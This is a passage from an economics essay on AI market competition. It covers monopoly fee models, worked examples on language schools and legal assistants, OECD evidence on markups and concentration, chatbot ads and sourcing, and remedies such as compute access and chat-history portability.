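The OECD is more worried. It lists data feedback loops among the forces that could entrench early leaders, citing Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, among others on these risks. In Hagiu and Wright's earlier model, a newcomer that learned quickly could catch up by selling at a loss, but it might never get started if the service was free. Chatbots fall between these cases because their basic versions are free, but companies limit how much free users can ask, since answering questions costs money. A newcomer can set a higher limit, which works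 like a price cut, if investors are willing to pay for the computing. A free map app has no easy way to do the same.

### What a monopolist could charge

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) examine a country whose businesses buy AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee that every business pays regardless of size. Usage fees raise the cost of each unit, so customers pay higher prices. Customers also have less choice because access fees reduce the number of businesses that can operate.

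Suppose 100 companies sell online language lessons. Each has fixed costs of $1 million a year, and each lesson costs $30 in teachers' time. The companies differ in style, which lets each charge $45 a lesson. Households spend $300 million a year on lessons whatever the price, and they value having four times as many companies as much as halving the price. With AI, a lesson requires only $10 of teachers' time plus the usage fee.

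The supplier can't charge so much that a company would be better off teaching the old way. The higher the access fee, the lower the usage fee has to be.

| Arrangement | Usage fee per lesson | Access fee per company | Companies | Price per lesson | Price adjusted for variety (no AI = 100) | Supplier's revenue ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 100 | $45.00 | 100 | 0 |
| No limit on fees | $10.80 | $1.08m | 48 | $31.20 | 100 | 156 |
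| Usage fee capped at $5 | $5.00 | $3.00m | 25 | $22.50 | 100 | 142 |
| Access fee banned | $20.00 | $0 | 100 | $45.00 | 100 | 133 |
| Usage fee capped and access fee banned | $5.00 | $0 | 100 | $22.50 | 50 | 67 |

(The figures come from solving this part of the model with wages and incomes held fixed and with AI that costs nothing to supply.)

Without regulation, AI cuts the price of a lesson by almost a third, but more than half of the companies close and customers end up no better off. Capping the AI supplier's usage fee makes lessons even cheaper, but the supplier responds by almost tripling its access fee. Nearly half of the remaining companies then close, and customers lose everything they had gained. Customers benefit only when the government limits both fees. An authority that judged the market by lesson prices alone would miss the harm.

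In the full model, wages also change because businesses that adopt AI need fewer workers, and the displaced workers move into other industries and push down pay there. The AI supplier is foreign, so its fees also leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton identify conditions under which displaced workers suffer a "double harm", first when cheap AI arrives and again when its price rises. The higher price doesn't bring their old jobs back, because businesses still save money by using AI.

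The economic model assumes a monopolist, but AI had several suppliers in 2026. If two of them offered equally good models to the language schools, each would try to undercut the other's fees. An open-weight model would also limit what they could charge. Athey and Scott Morton mention both possibilities, and they acknowledge that if profits are the main reward for developing advanced AI, strict limits on fees could slow progress.

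### When lower prices lead to worse products

Many companies buy a general model, train it further on specialised data (fine-tuning) and sell the result. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes a theoretical market with one AI supplier and two such companies, which might, for example, sell AI legal assistants to law firms. The companies pay the supplier to fine-tune the model on their data, and pay again each time a customer uses it.

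Government can increase price competition by making prices easier to compare. In the model, this raises consumer surplus only if computing or preparing the data is expensive. Lower prices reduce the profit from each customer, so companies have less reason to spend money on improving their products.

Suppose a rule leads both companies to cut the monthly price of their legal assistants by $30. If fine-tuning is cheap, the companies will have been doing a lot of it and may cut back sharply, making the assistants worth $45 a month less to customers. Customers are then $15 worse off. If fine-tuning costs three times as much, the companies cut back by only a third as much. The assistants lose $15 of value, and customers are $15 better off. (This is a simplified version of the mechanism, with invented numbers.)

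In the model, measures that increase competition on quality always help consumers. For example, a regulator can stop companies from making false claims about their products, as the FTC did with DoNotPay, which had advertised the "world's first robot lawyer". Once customers can tell which assistant is better, a company gains more by improving its own. The AI supplier earns more from the extra fine-tuning, and the companies that sell the assistants earn less.

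Qian and colleagues found that subsidies for computing help consumers only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap, which is the opposite of the pattern for price competition. As computing costs fall, a government may therefore need to rely less on price competition and more on subsidies.

Spence's monopolist could also set quality too low, but a competitor might have helped. In this model, fiercer competition can itself lower quality, even though no company learns from its users. A fall in quality after prices drop is therefore not enough to show that a market needs a larger firm with more data.

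### Evidence on market power

*Competition in the age of AI*, an OECD paper from July 2026, compares companies that use AI with companies that develop it. Businesses that adopted older kinds of AI, which don't generate text or images, had no significant increase in market power. Markups, the gap between price and cost, tended to grow faster at companies that patented AI inventions, particularly in information and communication technology, where companies sell AI. Sales also tended to be more concentrated where a few companies did most of the AI innovation.

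These are correlations, and companies that were already becoming more profitable may have had more money for research. Higher markups can also reflect better products. In generative AI, the paper found opportunities for small companies as well as advantages for companies that already had strong capabilities. AI start-ups attracted a lot of investment, but large incumbents often bought them.

People who use free chatbots may first notice market power in the ads. PPC Land reports that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026. Perplexity, a smaller company, dropped its own ad tests because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. People who dislike ads can therefore switch to another chatbot, which limits how many ads OpenAI can show.

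Biased advice from a chatbot is harder to notice. In May 2026 the Autorité asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions. For questions about choosing what to buy, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 87.4 per cent of the time but cited it in only 1 per cent of its answers. The Autorité warned that its tests were too limited to be definitive. Still, users who can't see where a recommendation comes from will find it hard to tell whether a company paid for it, and may not switch if the advice gets worse.

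### User data and computing power need different remedies

Requiring OpenAI to share its users' conversations would help rivals only to the extent that conversations improve models. It would also expose very private information, since people tell chatbots things they might never type into a search engine. Abbott and Marar argue that forced sharing would discourage companies from building the services that generate the data. For products like Cursor, where quick feedback from users clearly helps, a rival would need fresh records as well as old ones.

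Sharing data would not help a company that can't get enough chips. The OECD reports that Nvidia had 90 per cent of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and that three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud computing market. Rivals that lack computing power need access to chips and data centres on fair terms, or a good open-weight model that somebody else has paid to train. The Autorité wants regulators to watch the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models, as well as large technology companies' investments in competing AI developers.

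Leading AI companies might also use their best models to develop the next ones. The OECD lists such self-improvement among the risks to competition, along with developers giving only selected customers access to their most capable models. A company with this advantage could stay ahead without having more users or chips than its rivals. To catch up, rivals would need access to the model itself, but granting it could conflict with keeping dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

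Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They argue that a few months of high profits reward a company for advancing the technology, and that followers then bring prices down. They especially oppose regulating AI companies like electricity utilities, because a regulator would have to decide what a good model is while experts still disagree about how to build one. This is a reasonable argument against setting prices and quality standards, but it depends on followers continuing to catch up. It also doesn't justify letting a company keep rivals away from customers.

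Two of the French proposals would make switching easier without requiring a regulator to decide how much user data is worth. Letting people take their chat histories with them would make it easier to leave a chatbot that has a lot of information about them. A new provider could use the history immediately because it describes the person who has just switched. The Autorité also wants people to have a real choice of assistant on the devices and apps they already use. Meta shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp's business service in January 2026 and later offered to let them back for a fee. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access while an investigation continues.
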